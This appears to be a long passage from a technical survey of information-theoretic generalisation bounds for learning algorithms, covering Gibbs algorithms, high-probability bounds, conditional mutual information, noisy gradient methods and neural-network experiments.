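With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the best β is about 118, which guarantees a loss within 0.118 of the best hypothesis's loss. Minimising the training loss guarantees a loss within 0.059, half that gap. The Gibbs algorithm has the better guarantee only when Q already favours the best hypothesis. If Q gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2, then β = 37 guarantees a loss within 0.037 of the best.

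There are also exact expressions for the gap of the Gibbs algorithm, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes. Aminian and co-authors found this one:

gap = [I(S;W) + D(P_W ⊗ P_S || P_{W,S})]/β

The second term is the mutual information with the two distributions swapped. The proof of the formula starts from the log of the output density, log Q(w) − βL_s(w) − log K(s), where K(s) is the normalising constant. It compares the mean of this log density when W comes from S with its mean when W and S are independent. The terms in Q and K have the same mean in both cases, so the difference is β times the gap. Subtracting log P_W(w) from the log density doesn't change this difference, but lets it be written as the sum of the two divergences.

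The noisy average of 100 fair coin tosses, which is a Gibbs algorithm with β = 50, has a mutual information of about 0.11 nats and a swapped divergence of about 0.14. Dividing their sum, 0.25, by β gives the generalisation gap of 0.005. The formula holds for any loss with finite expectations and needs no sub-Gaussian assumption, but both divergences depend on the unknown μ.

### Changes to the inequality in 2026

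Recent work mostly keeps the central bound and changes the arguments around it. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) bounds an event's probability under one distribution using its probability under a second distribution and a divergence between the two. The proof reduces each outcome to whether the event happened. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the resulting binary distributions cannot exceed the original divergence, which limits the event's probability under the first distribution. The paper also proves that no tighter limit can be derived from only the divergence and the event's probability under the second distribution.

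The method improves the known inequalities for several divergences, including the squared Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and reproduces the best existing inequality for the KL divergence. These improvements apply to bounds on the probability of a large realised gap. For the expected gap, Liu and colleagues recover Xu and Raginsky's bound only up to a constant factor, so the decoupling proof remains the better way to bound it.

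Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, connect the bounds above to those based on the conditional mutual information (CMI) of a learner. Their analysis starts with n + m draws from μ and picks n of them at random for training. It then measures how well the output tells which ones were picked, for someone who knows all n + m. They also divide the draws into k blocks and treat each block separately. For losses in [0, 1] and a finite set of hypotheses, letting m grow without limit gives

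|gap| ≤ (1/k) Σ_i √((k/(2n)) I(W; B_i))

where B_i is the i-th block of n/k training examples. One block gives the bound with I(S;W), and n blocks give the individual-example bound.

Lu and colleagues test the family of bounds on the average of n coin tosses with squared loss. With m = 1, the bound stays near 0.589 as n grows, because someone who knows all n + 1 tosses can tell from the average whether the omitted toss was heads or tails. For a fair coin, that is 0.693 nats of information at any sample size. Larger values of m give much smaller bounds, which approach the one from I(S;W).

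Even the individual-example bound is of order 1/√n in this problem, while the true gap is 2p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of heads. For a fair coin and 100 tosses, the bound is 0.050 and the gap is 0.005. For 10,000 tosses, the bound is 0.005 and the gap is 0.00005. Lu and colleagues also give bounds that use the information in the losses instead of the output, and one of these is exact in some problems. These bounds must be worked out again for each loss function.

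## Whether an average guarantee protects a single dataset or repeated use

The information bound limits the expected generalisation gap, but a user with one sample and one output needs a limit on the realised gap. Hellström and colleagues use the term "single-draw bound" for a guarantee that holds with high probability over both the sample and the algorithm's randomness. Uniform stability gives such a bound for deterministic algorithms, and the bound depends on the failure probability δ only through log(1/δ). The information-theoretic approach also gives a single-draw bound, but the sample size it requires grows as 1/δ.

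### The cost of a small failure probability

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* first bounds the average size of the realised gap, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. Treat the sign of the realised gap as an extra part of the output. It has two possible values, so it adds at most log 2 nats, and the decoupling argument gives

E|L_μ(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √(2σ²(I(S;W) + log 2)/n)

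Markov's inequality then gives a guarantee for a single dataset, since a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. This method needs a lot of data. For a loss in [0, 1] and 1 nat of information, it takes about 847,000 examples to keep the realised gap within 0.1 with 99% probability.

A theorem by Xu and Raginsky needs far fewer. The realised gap is at most a in size, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

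n ≥ (8σ²/a²)(I(S;W)/δ + log(2/δ))

For the same values, the formula requires about 21,000 examples. With no information, it requires about 1,060, and Hoeffding's inequality alone requires 265. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the requirement to about 202,000 examples with 1 nat of information, but only to about 1,520 with none.

### The monitor

The proof adapts a thought experiment from Bassily and colleagues' work on adaptive data analysis. The algorithm runs m times, each time on an independent sample of n examples. A monitor with access to μ picks the run with the largest realised gap, in absolute value, and reports that run's output, its number and the sign of its gap.

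The m outputs together carry m × I(S;W) nats of information about the m samples. Given these outputs, the monitor's report has only 2m possible values, so it adds at most log(2m) nats.

Second, the decoupling argument applies to the selected run:

E[largest gap] ≤ √((2σ²/n)(m I(S;W) + log(2m)))

Third, suppose the theorem fails, so that a single run has a realised gap above a with probability greater than δ. Let m be 1/δ rounded down. Then at least one of the m runs has a gap above a with probability greater than 1/2, and the expected largest gap is more than a/2.

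Fourth, combining the two inequalities gives an n smaller than the theorem requires, which is a contradiction.

The factor 1/δ comes from the first step, because 100 runs reveal 100 times as much information as one. Bassily and colleagues invented the monitor for differential privacy, which doesn't have this problem. Each example belongs to only one run, so changing it affects only that run, and 100 runs together have the same privacy parameter ε as one. Only the small allowance for exceptions has to shrink as the number of runs grows. The failure probabilities in their results therefore fall exponentially under differential privacy, but only polynomially under KL-stability or total-variation stability.

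Feldman and Steinke have a shorter proof. Let p be the probability that the realised gap exceeds a, and let q be the probability of the same event when W is paired with an independent sample. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between a coin with bias p and a coin with bias q is at most I(S;W). That divergence is also at least p log(1/q) − log 2, so

p ≤ (I(S;W) + log 2)/log(1/q)

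Hoeffding's inequality gives q ≤ 2exp(−2na²) for a loss in [0, 1], so 8,500 examples are now enough in the running example. The monitor argument needs fewer examples than the shorter proof when the information is very small. If I(S;W) is at most δ log(2/δ), which is 0.053 nats here, the monitor argument needs about 2,120 examples and the shorter proof needs about 3,800.

### A learner that rarely memorises

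Both proofs leave a factor of 1/δ that no better proof could remove. Suppose a learner receives 72 inputs drawn uniformly from a set of 144, and every true label is 1. With probability 0.01, it memorises the data and outputs a rule that predicts 1 on its training inputs and 0 on all others. Otherwise, it ignores the data and outputs a rule that always predicts 1.

In one run out of 100, the learner memorises its sample. Its training loss is then 0, but its loss on new data is at least 0.5 because at least half of the possible inputs lie outside the sample. The memorised output identifies a subset of the 144 inputs, which takes at most 144 log 2, or about 100 nats. Averaged over all runs, I(S;W) is therefore at most 1 nat. The expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is 0.006, but 1% of users get a model with a gap of at least 0.5. If the output were independent of the sample,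 the probability of such a gap would be below 10^-15.

Memorising n examples takes information proportional to n. A learner that memorises them with probability δ can therefore keep its total information near 1 nat on average, as long as n is at most about 1/δ.

A milder version shows how the requirement depends on a. Suppose each example's label is a fair coin flip, and in its rare runs the learner outputs the majority label it has seen at each input. With 1,500 examples, each of the 144 inputs has about ten labels, and the realised gap in those runs averages 0.12 and almost always exceeds 0.1. The information is again at most 1 nat. For a gap of 0.1 and a failure probability of about 1%, the sample size sufficient for every 1-nat learner therefore lies roughly between 1,500 and 8,500.

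Uniform stability doesn't exclude these learners either, because changing one training example changes their losses by at most 0.01, averaged over the algorithm's randomness. The high-probability theorems for uniform stability assume a deterministic algorithm, so a fair comparison needs a deterministic learner with the same fault.

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) built one in *Learners that Use Little Information*. All labels are again 1, and the inputs are uniform on a very large finite set. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a list of about 2^n/n subsets, each containing at most half of the inputs. If the whole sample falls inside a subset on the list, the learner outputs a rule that predicts 1 on the first such subset and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise, it outputs the rule that always predicts 1.

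A given subset contains the whole sample with probability about 2^(−n), and a suitable list of subsets makes the total probability of a match between 1/n and 4/n. After a match, the training error is 0 and the true error is at least 1/2, so the failure probability is at least 1/n. Naming the subset takes information of order n, but a match has probability of order 1/n, so I(S;W) stays below a constant for every n. Therefore, no bound that uses only the mutual information can replace 1/δ with log(1/δ).

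This failure depends only on the data, so a user with an unlucky sample gets the bad rule on every run. The learner's uniform stability constant is 1, because replacing one example can move the sample out of a subset and change a prediction. The fault therefore shows up in this worst-case constant but not in the averaged information.

Defenders of average guarantees can reply that such a learner is easy to repair with a standard method, which Bassily, Moran and colleagues analyse. The method splits the data into, say, eight parts, runs the algorithm on each, and keeps the output with the lowest loss on further held-out examples. If each run reaches the target loss on new data with probability at least 1/2, all eight miss it with probability at most 1/256. The number of parts grows only as log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With eight parts, the information the final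 output reveals is at most eight times that of one run, plus log 8. However, each run trains on only a fraction of the data, and the guarantee covers the combined procedure instead of the original algorithm.

### Maximal leakage and private algorithms

A stricter measure of information can bring back log(1/δ) without changing the algorithm. For discrete outputs, the maximal leakage is

leakage = log Σ_w max_s P(W = w | S = s)

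where the maximum covers every dataset with positive probability. Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, start from a known bound:

P(|L_μ(W) − L_S(W)| ≥ a) ≤ 2 exp(leakage − na²/(2σ²))

With 1 nat of leakage, 315 examples are enough to keep the generalisation gap within 0.1 with probability at least 99%. The learner that memorises 72 inputs with probability 0.01 has at most 1 nat of mutual information but about 95 nats of leakage, so this bound doesn't give it that guarantee.

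Leakage depends on μ only through which datasets have nonzero probability, so a dataset with probability 10^-24 counts as much as a typical one, as it does in uniform stability. The better dependence on δ therefore comes from giving up the average over μ.

The new results in the 2026 paper are formulas that bound the leakage and the mutual information of private algorithms. They apply when each example takes one of K values and the algorithm ignores order. The dataset is then fully described by K counts, and there are at most (n + 1)^(K−1) possible lists of counts, so the leakage of any such algorithm is at most (K − 1) log(n + 1). Differential privacy reduces this further. Datasets with similar counts lead to similar output distributions, so the proof groups them and keeps one representative per group. For an (ε, 0)-differentially private algorithm with 1/n < ε ≤ 1,

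leakage ≤ (K − 1) log(e(nε + 1))

With binary data, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound on the leakage is 5.6 nats, compared with 100 from the standard bound, nε. The paper's best bound on the mutual information, which also uses the fact that the counts in most samples are close to their expected values, is about 4.2 nats. The mutual information bound is smaller but gives a weaker guarantee. For a gap of 0.1, it limits the failure probability to about 25% through Feldman and Steinke's inequality, while the leakage bound limits it to about one in a million.

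The formulas become weak when examples can take many values. With K = 1,000 possible values and the same n and ε, the new leakage bound is about 5,600 nats, which is worse than nε. Even 100 nats is too much to certify a gap of 0.1 with 1,000 examples. Liu, Shiu and colleagues don't cover continuous data.

### Repeated use

Researchers often use the same dataset for several analyses, and the result of one influences the choice of the next. A researcher might use the same examples to select features and then train a model, or test one model after another on the same benchmark.

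Bassily and colleagues describe how much this can matter when estimating the means of k functions with values in [0, 1]. If the analyst fixes all k functions in advance, the sample averages are accurate to within an error a when the sample size n is of order log(k)/a². If each function may depend on earlier answers, n has to be of order k/a², because an analyst can ask about many random functions and then use their exact sample averages to construct a new function whose sample average is far from its true mean.

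Information stability with respect to μ doesn't prevent this. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from μ, which is generally no longer true once an output is known. Suppose a sample has 1,000 fair labels. A first algorithm publishes the first ten. A second algorithm takes ten labels as input and publishes the whole sample if they match the sample's first ten. Otherwise, it publishes nothing.

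The first algorithm has 6.9 nats of erasure information. The second has about 0.7 nats for any ten labels fixed in advance, because those labels match with probability 1/1,024. Both are very stable under μ, at less than 0.01 nats per example. But when the second algorithm runs on the first's output, the labels always match and it publishes the whole sample, which is 693 nats.

A simpler example shows that uniform stability also fails. A first learner always predicts 1 but stores a copy of its training data in an unused field, which leaves γ at 0. A second step reads the copy and outputs a rule that predicts 1 on the stored inputs and 0 elsewhere. This step doesn't access the original dataset, so it also has γ = 0, but the two steps together memorise the sample. Mutual information already counts the copy in the first learner's output, and by the data-processing inequality, the second step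 cannot increase it.

### Stability over all distributions

Feldman and Steinke restore composition by strengthening Raginsky's condition. They require

(1/n) Σ_i I(W; Z_i | S^-i) ≤ ε

for every distribution of the dataset, including distributions in which the examples depend on each other. The second algorithm in the example above fails this test. If the first ten labels are certain to match, it reveals nearly every other label, at almost log 2 nats per example.

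The proof of composition uses the chain rule. For two outputs W_1 and W_2,

I(W_1, W_2; Z_i | S^-i) = I(W_1; Z_i | S^-i) + I(W_2; Z_i | S^-i, W_1)

The last term measures how much the second algorithm reveals when the data follow their distribution given W_1. The condition covers this distribution even though it is usually not a product distribution. Averaging over i shows that the combination of an ε-stable and an ε'-stable algorithm is (ε + ε')-stable. If the draws in the original sample are independent, the total bounds I(S;W) in the usual way.

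Nobody can check every distribution directly, so Feldman and Steinke use a sufficient condition. For every dataset, the KL divergence that results from leaving out one example must be small on average over the n positions. This condition is weaker than KL-stability and also composes additively.

Because the condition covers all distributions, it cannot take advantage of a favourable μ. The vote among 101 labels reveals only 1.7 × 10^-24 nats per example when 90% of labels are ones. But it reveals 0.35 nats per example if the dataset is equally likely to be any sequence that splits 51 to 50, in either direction. The condition has to allow for this second case even if μ makes such datasets almost impossible.

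An average guarantee allows accurate answers to many adaptive questions. Feldman and Steinke's algorithm answers each question with the sample average plus Gaussian noise, scaled to the function's standard deviation on the sample, with a small minimum. Each answer changes little when one example is left out, and composition extends this stability to the whole sequence of answers. If an analyst has a million examples and asks for the means of 1,000 functions, each with standard deviation 0.1, the expected largest error is at most about 0.0044. Splitting the data so that each question gets 1,000 fresh examples would give a largest error of about 0.011.

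There is another way to defend mutual information. Xu and Raginsky point out that the chain rule already accounts for repeated use:

I(S; W_1, ..., W_k) = Σ_j I(S; W_j | W_1, ..., W_(j−1))

This is exact. For the two algorithms that publish labels, it correctly gives 6.9 nats for the first and about 686 for the second. But each term is hard to bound without knowing how earlier outputs have changed the distribution of the data. Feldman and Steinke give an example of how bad the worst case can be. If the sample average is equally likely to be 0 or 1, releasing it with Gaussian noise of variance 1 reveals a constant amount of information, however large n is. Yet the same release depends so little on any single data point that, in their accounting, it adds at most 1/n to the final bound.

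Composition doesn't remove the factor 1/δ, because the final step still uses mutual information. Feldman and Steinke's guarantee bounds the expected largest error, and using Markov's inequality to turn it into a guarantee that holds with 90% probability multiplies the bound by ten. Differential privacy composes and gives exponentially small failure probabilities, but the usual private method adds noise in proportion to a function's range, which is more than necessary when the function's standard deviation is much smaller. An earlier algorithm by Feldman and Steinke has error bounds that scale with the standard deviation and hold with high probability. It uses a private version of the median of means, which averages each function over separate blocks of data and takes an approximate median of the results.

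## Learners with and without added noise

Feldman and Steinke make their answers to repeated questions stable by adding Gaussian noise to each one. Adding noise during training has the same effect, and some of the best information-stability results for the gradient methods that train neural networks rely on it. But most training runs add no such noise, and the mutual information between the sample and the weights can then be infinite.

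### Gradient steps with Gaussian noise

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, analyse algorithms that update their weights by

W_t = W_(t−1) − η_t F(W_(t−1), V_t) + ξ_t

Here V_t is the training example used at step t, and F is an update direction of length at most L. The noise ξ_t is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ_t in each of the d coordinates. When F is the gradient of the loss, the method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The choice of V_t may depend on earlier choices but not on the weights.

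The proof has four steps.

The sample S affects the weights only through the examples used, V_1, ..., V_T. By the data-processing inequality, I(S;W) is at most the mutual information between these examples and the whole sequence of weights W_1, ..., W_T.

Second, the chain rule splits this information into one term per step. Given W_(t−1), the new weights depend on the examples only through V_t, so each term is at most I(W_t; V_t | W_(t−1)).

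The third step compares the distribution of W_t with a reference distribution that does not depend on the example, a Gaussian centred on W_(t−1). Any such reference gives an upper bound on the information. The two Gaussians have the same variance and their means differ by at most η_t L, so the KL divergence is at most η_t²L²/(2ρ_t²).

Fourth, add up the steps and insert the total into the central information bound:

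|gap| ≤ √((σ²/n) Σ_t η_t²L²/ρ_t²)

The proof does not use convexity or smoothness, and F need not be related to the loss. The bound also holds for any output computed from the sequence of weights, such as their average.

For a loss in [0, 1], σ² = 1/4. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and η/ρ = 0.1, each step adds at most 0.005 nats. After 1,000 steps the total is at most 5 nats, and the bound on the gap is about 0.016. After 100,000 steps, or ten passes through the data, the bound is about 0.16.

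This requires a lot of noise. At η/ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation in each coordinate is ten times the longest possible gradient step. For convex losses and constant step sizes, Pensia and colleagues prove that the training loss of the averaged weights exceeds the minimum by at most

G²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + dρ²/(2η)

where G is the distance from the starting weights to the minimiser. With G = L = 1, ρ = 10η and 100,000 steps, the best choice of η guarantees a training loss within 0.10 of the minimum for 10 weights. For 1,000 weights it guarantees only 1.0, which the starting weights already achieve. The number of weights does not appear in the bound on the gap, but it returns in the cost of the noise.

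The bound grows more slowly if the steps shrink over time. If η_t = c/t and ρ_t² = η_t, the sum in the bound is at most cL²(1 + log T). With c = 1 and the other values unchanged, the bound rises only from 0.014 after 1,000 steps to 0.018 after 100,000. Pensia and colleagues note that Mou and co-authors obtained a better rate, 1/n, but only for the final weights and uniform sampling.

Bu and colleagues improve the bound by working with one example at a time. Once all the other examples are known, only the steps that use Z_i can provide information about it. If the algorithm goes through the data without repetition, it has used a tenth of the examples once each after 1,000 steps, and the bound is 0.005 instead of 0.016. After ten full passes with constant step sizes, the bound is no better than before. With step sizes c/t, it grows with the logarithm of the number of passes instead of the number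 of steps.

### Bounds that stop growing with training time

Later noise can erase information that earlier training steps revealed, but counting information step by step ignores this. *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) gave bounds that do not grow with training time. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) obtained such bounds by tracking the KL divergence during training. The 2023 bounds shrink to zero as the sample grows, for any number of steps and even with a fixed step size. They require a smooth loss and dissipativity, meaning that the gradient pulls the weights back when they are far from the origin.

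A much shorter argument applies to continuous-time Langevin dynamics, the limit of very small steps that use the gradient of the whole training loss. In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025), the weights start from a distribution p_0 that does not depend on the data, and the temperature τ sets the strength of the noise. If weight decay is matched to p_0, or if the weights are confined to a box and start uniformly distributed in it, the process has a stationary distribution p_∞ proportional to p_0(w) exp(−L_S(w)/τ), which is the distribution the Gibbs algorithm samples from.

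Let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t. Running the same process from two starting distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and p_∞ stays where it is, so

D(p_t||p_∞) ≤ D(p_0||p_∞)

Harel and colleagues describe this as a generalised second law of thermodynamics. Inserting the formula for p_∞ cancels its normalising constant and leaves

D(p_t||p_0) ≤ (E_(p_0)[L_S] − E_(p_t)[L_S])/τ

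The right side is the fall in training loss since the start, divided by the temperature τ. The left side, averaged over samples, is at least I(S;W). If the training loss is non-negative, I(S;W) therefore never exceeds the initial loss divided by τ, however long training lasts. This bound holds even when the process is far from its stationary distribution.

The training loss can differ from the loss used to measure the gap. For example, a binary classifier that starts by giving both labels equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or 0.693. With τ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the information is at most 69 nats and the gap in error rate is at most 0.059. This bound does not depend on gradient lengths or dimension. Harel and colleagues also bound the gap with probability 1 − δ over the sample, and this bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Their version for a single run replaces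 the average initial loss with the largest possible initial loss.

The bound depends on the temperature τ. Bu and colleagues point out that SGLD users often set τ in proportion to 1/n. With τ = 1/n, the bound in this example is 0.589 at every sample size.

### A stable learner with infinite information

Pensia and colleagues' bound becomes infinite as the noise shrinks to zero. A tighter bound on I(S;W) would not avoid this, because I(S;W) itself is generally infinite for gradient descent without noise when the data are continuous.

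The information also depends on the shape of the noise. Pensia and colleagues note that it is infinite if each step adds noise drawn from the surface of a unit ball. If the noise comes from the whole ball, the information is at most Td log(1 + L). In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two algorithms barely differ. The finite bound is not much use either, since it is about 693,000 nats for T = 1,000 steps, d = 1,000 weights and L = 1.

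The sample mean is an example of the problem that involves no training dynamics. Suppose 100 examples are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], W is their average, and the loss of w on an example z is (w − z)². Replacing one example changes W by at most 0.01 and the loss by at most 0.02, so the learner is 0.02-uniformly stable. The expected generalisation gap is twice the variance of one example divided by n, or about 0.0017.

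Yet I(S;W) is infinite, because the sample determines W exactly and the marginal distribution of W is continuous. Each further decimal place of W adds about 2.3 nats of information, without limit, although the later digits have almost no effect on the loss.

The information about a single example can still be finite, because the other 99 examples act as noise. For Gaussian data, Bu and colleagues calculate that I(W; Z_i) is (1/2) log(n/(n − 1)), which is 0.005 nats for n = 100. The value for uniform data is almost the same, which gives an individual-example bound of 0.050. But this works only if the learner blends each example with many others. If the weights contain an exact copy of one continuous example, the information about that example is infinite too.

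### Recognising the training examples

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, observe that revealing one example does little harm to generalisation, even though that example can contain infinite information. To address this, they introduced the original version of conditional mutual information (CMI), which pairs each training example with one unused example.

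Draw n pairs of examples from μ. For each pair, toss a fair coin to decide which example enters the training sample. Let R be the list of pairs and U = (U_1, ..., U_n) the coin tosses. The CMI of the learner is

CMI = I(W; U | R)

The tosses have 2^n equally likely outcomes, so the CMI is at most n log 2. Each example contributes at most one bit, whether it is a label or an image. The CMI is zero if the output is independent of the sample, and it is n log 2 if the output always identifies every training example.

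The bound follows from the decoupling argument with the pairs held fixed. For a loss in [0, 1], the difference between the losses on the two examples in a pair lies between −1 and 1. If W were independent of the coin tosses, each toss would make this difference positive or negative with equal probability, so it would have mean zero and sub-Gaussian parameter 1. Hence

|gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n)

The CMI gives a useful bound for learning classifiers that predict 1 above a cut-off on the real line, a problem that no MI-stable learner can solve. If the learner puts the cut-off at the smallest training input labelled 1, its output depends on one of 2n known examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the CMI is then at most log(2n). For n = 10,000, this is 9.9 nats, and the gap is at most 0.045.

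If some cut-off fits all the data, this learner has zero training loss, and another of their theorems bounds its expected loss on new data by 3 CMI/n, or 0.003. The expected loss is actually at most 1/(n + 1), about 0.0001, because a new input causes an error only if it is the smallest of the inputs labelled 1 among all n + 1 inputs.

For the sample mean, however, the CMI takes its maximum value. With continuous data, different choices from the 100 pairs almost surely give different averages, so W determines all the coin tosses. The bound is no longer infinite, but at √(2 log 2), or about 1.18, it is still useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

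*Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) measures the information about one coin toss at a time. This does not help with the sample mean either, because W still identifies each toss when all the pairs are known. Conditioning on only the pair in question does help, because the other examples are then unknown and act as noise again. Lu and colleagues show that this version shrinks as 1/√n for the average of coin tosses. The CMI is also too large in some convex problems that uniformly stable learners solve.

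### From weights to predictions

Weights can identify the training examples through details that never affect a prediction. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore measure the information in the predictions. Let F_i be the learner's two predictions on the inputs of pair i. For a loss in [0, 1],

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i E√(2 I_R(F_i; U_i))

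where I_R is the information with the pairs fixed at R, and the expectation is over the pairs. The proof applies the CMI argument to each pair. Since the predictions are a function of the weights and the known inputs, the data-processing inequality ensures that they never carry more information about the coin toss than the weights do.

The bound needs the predictions on both the training example and the unused example in each pair. A rule that memorises its training examples and gives one fixed answer everywhere else makes the same prediction on every unused example, so those predictions alone would carry no information about the coin tosses despite a large gap. Predictions on the training examples alone can carry a lot of information even when the gap is small, because someone who knows both labels in a pair could often work out the coin toss by checking which label the prediction matches.

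Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example in which switching from weights to predictions greatly improves the bound. A learner that chooses a cut-off could store its whole training sample in the cut-off's low-order digits and still classify well, which would make every bound based on W useless. But 10,000 pairs contain 20,000 known inputs, which a cut-off can label in only 20,001 ways, so all the predictions together carry at most 9.9 nats. The gap is therefore at most 0.045, whatever those digits contain.

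The same counting argument applies to any set of binary classifiers with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. If this dimension is D and 2n > D + 1, the information is at most D log(2en/D). The resulting bound on the gap has the classical order √(D log(n/D)/n) and holds for every learner, deterministic or randomised, that outputs a classifier from the set.

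The sample mean, however, predicts W itself at every input, so a single prediction still determines every coin toss.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

For learners with continuous predictions, Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the predictions during the analysis and then account for its effect on the loss. The learner itself does not need added noise.

Let f(S, x) be the prediction at input x of a deterministic learner trained on S. Predictions have d coordinates, where d is now the dimension of a prediction and not the number of weights. The learner is β self-stable if, for every i,

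E||f(S, X_i) − f(S^(i), X_i)||² ≤ β²

where X_i is the input of Z_i. In words, β limits the root-mean-square change in the prediction at an example when a fresh draw replaces it. If the loss is in [0, 1] and changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, then

|gap| ≤ d^(1/4) √(8Lβ)

The proof adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to each coordinate of each prediction.

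The noise moves a prediction by at most ρ√d in expectation, so it changes each expected loss by at most Lρ√d. The gap is the difference between two expected losses, so it changes by at most 2Lρ√d.

Second, the prediction bound applies to the noisy learner. Conditioning on all the pairs and every coin toss except U_i can only increase the information that the noisy predictions on pair i give about U_i. Two training sets then remain possible, differing in one example, and each gives a Gaussian distribution for these predictions. If the noiseless predictions on the pair differ between the two training sets by a total squared distance of Δ², the KL divergence between the Gaussians is Δ²/(2ρ²). By convexity, the information about a fair coin toss is at most half of this, Δ²/(4ρ²).

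Third, each example in the pair belongs to one training set and is absent from the other. Self-stability therefore limits the expected squared change at each example to β², and the average of Δ² is at most 2β². The average information is at most β²/(2ρ²), so the noisy learner's gap is at most β/ρ.

Fourth, adding the two effects gives

|gap| ≤ β/ρ + 2Lρ√d

The terms are equal at ρ² = β/(2L√d), which minimises the sum and gives the theorem.

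The theorem applies to the sample mean. Replacing one of 100 examples drawn uniformly from [0, 1] with a fresh draw changes their average by 0.0041 in root mean square, and the squared loss has Lipschitz constant L = 2 on that interval. With these values, the theorem bounds the generalisation error by 0.26. The proof can clip the noisy predictions to [0, 1] without weakening this result.

| Bound for the mean of 100 uniform examples | Value |
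|---|---|
| Mutual information I(S;W) | infinite |
| CMI | 1.18 |
| Self-stability, with noise in the proof | 0.26 |
| Individual example I(W; Z_i) | 0.050 |
| Uniform stability | 0.02 |
| Self-stability, without information theory | 0.0082 |
| True gap | 0.0017 |

The 0.0082 comes from the replace-one identity. The change in loss is at most L times the change in the prediction, so the gap is at most Lβ. This argument takes one line and needs no square root, dimension factor or added noise. For a loss in [0, 1], it gives a better bound than the theorem whenever either bound is below 1. The theorem does extend information stability to deterministic learners, but its bound is weaker than its stability assumption allows.

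Harutyunyan and colleagues also bound the mean square of the realised gap, which Lβ does not control. This bound requires predictions to be stable at the other training examples and at new inputs as well. For the mean of a million uniform examples, it limits the root-mean-square gap to about 0.22, while Feldman and Vondrák's bound for uniformly stable learners gives 0.0014.

### Experiments with neural networks

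Classification suits the prediction bound better because each F_i is just a pair of labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues first trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST dataset. They fixed the random seed, which makes training deterministic and the weight-based bounds infinite or trivial. For each of four sample sizes from 75 to 4,000, they drew five sets of pairs and trained on 30 random selections from each. They then estimated the information between the predicted labels and the coin tosses.

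The bound was informative even with 75 examples. Making every layer four times wider, for a total of about 3 million parameters, left the results largely unchanged, as did varying the seed. With 4,000 examples, the gap was about 1%.

They also fine-tuned a much larger image network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. Across sample sizes from 1,000 to 20,000, the bound was about three times the gap. At 20,000 examples the gap was 5% and the bound 16%. These figures come from 40 selections from a single set of pairs, so they do not show how much the results would vary with other data.

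SGLD allowed a direct comparison with a noise-based bound by Negrea and co-authors, which uses the variance of the gradients during training instead of their largest possible length. On 4,000 MNIST images, this bound was better than the prediction bound for the first 12 passes through the data. It then rose to very high values, while the prediction bound followed the gap closely from about the 16th pass. The experimenters had reduced the temperature during training, reaching 1/n after about 15 passes, and a bound that relies on noise gets worse as the noise fades. The contrast was sharper for the ResNet-50 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. After one pass the gap was about 0.02, the prediction bound 0.1 and the noise bound 0.45.

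The prediction bound was loosest early in the SGLD run on MNIST, when it was large but the generalisation gap was extremely small. Harutyunyan and colleagues connect this with membership attacks, which use a model's predictions to infer whether a given example was in its training data. Such attacks sometimes succeed against models that generalise well, so predictions can reveal which examples a model has seen even when its average loss is similar on seen and unseen examples.

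## Convex problems where information bounds fail and uniform stability succeeds

For neural networks, the only check on an information bound is the measured generalisation gap. Stochastic convex optimisation allows a stricter test because the best possible rate is known from theory. The hypotheses are vectors w in a ball of radius R centred at zero, and the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in w for every example. Gradient descent starts at zero and repeatedly steps against the gradient of the whole training loss. If a step leaves the ball, the algorithm moves to the nearest point inside it.

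Gradient descent with n² steps of size R/(Ln^1.5) is uniformly stable, and its generalisation gap is at most 8LR/√n. Its loss on new data exceeds the best hypothesis's loss by at most order LR/√n, and no algorithm has a better rate on all such problems. These guarantees do not depend on the dimension d. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) asked whether information bounds can give the same rate in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*.

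The natural bound for this setting is

|gap| ≤ LR√(2 I(S;W)/n)

The bound follows from applying the decoupling argument after subtracting the loss of the zero vector from every loss. The subtraction doesn't change the gap, and the resulting losses lie between −LR and LR.

The information bound has the right order on some problems. Suppose L = R = 1, each example is one of two opposite unit vectors with equal probability, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩, the negative inner product. A learner that minimises the training loss outputs the more common vector, so it is another form of the majority vote. The information bound is about 1.5 times the generalisation gap, while the uniform stability constant does not shrink as n grows.

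### Gradient descent on one-hot examples

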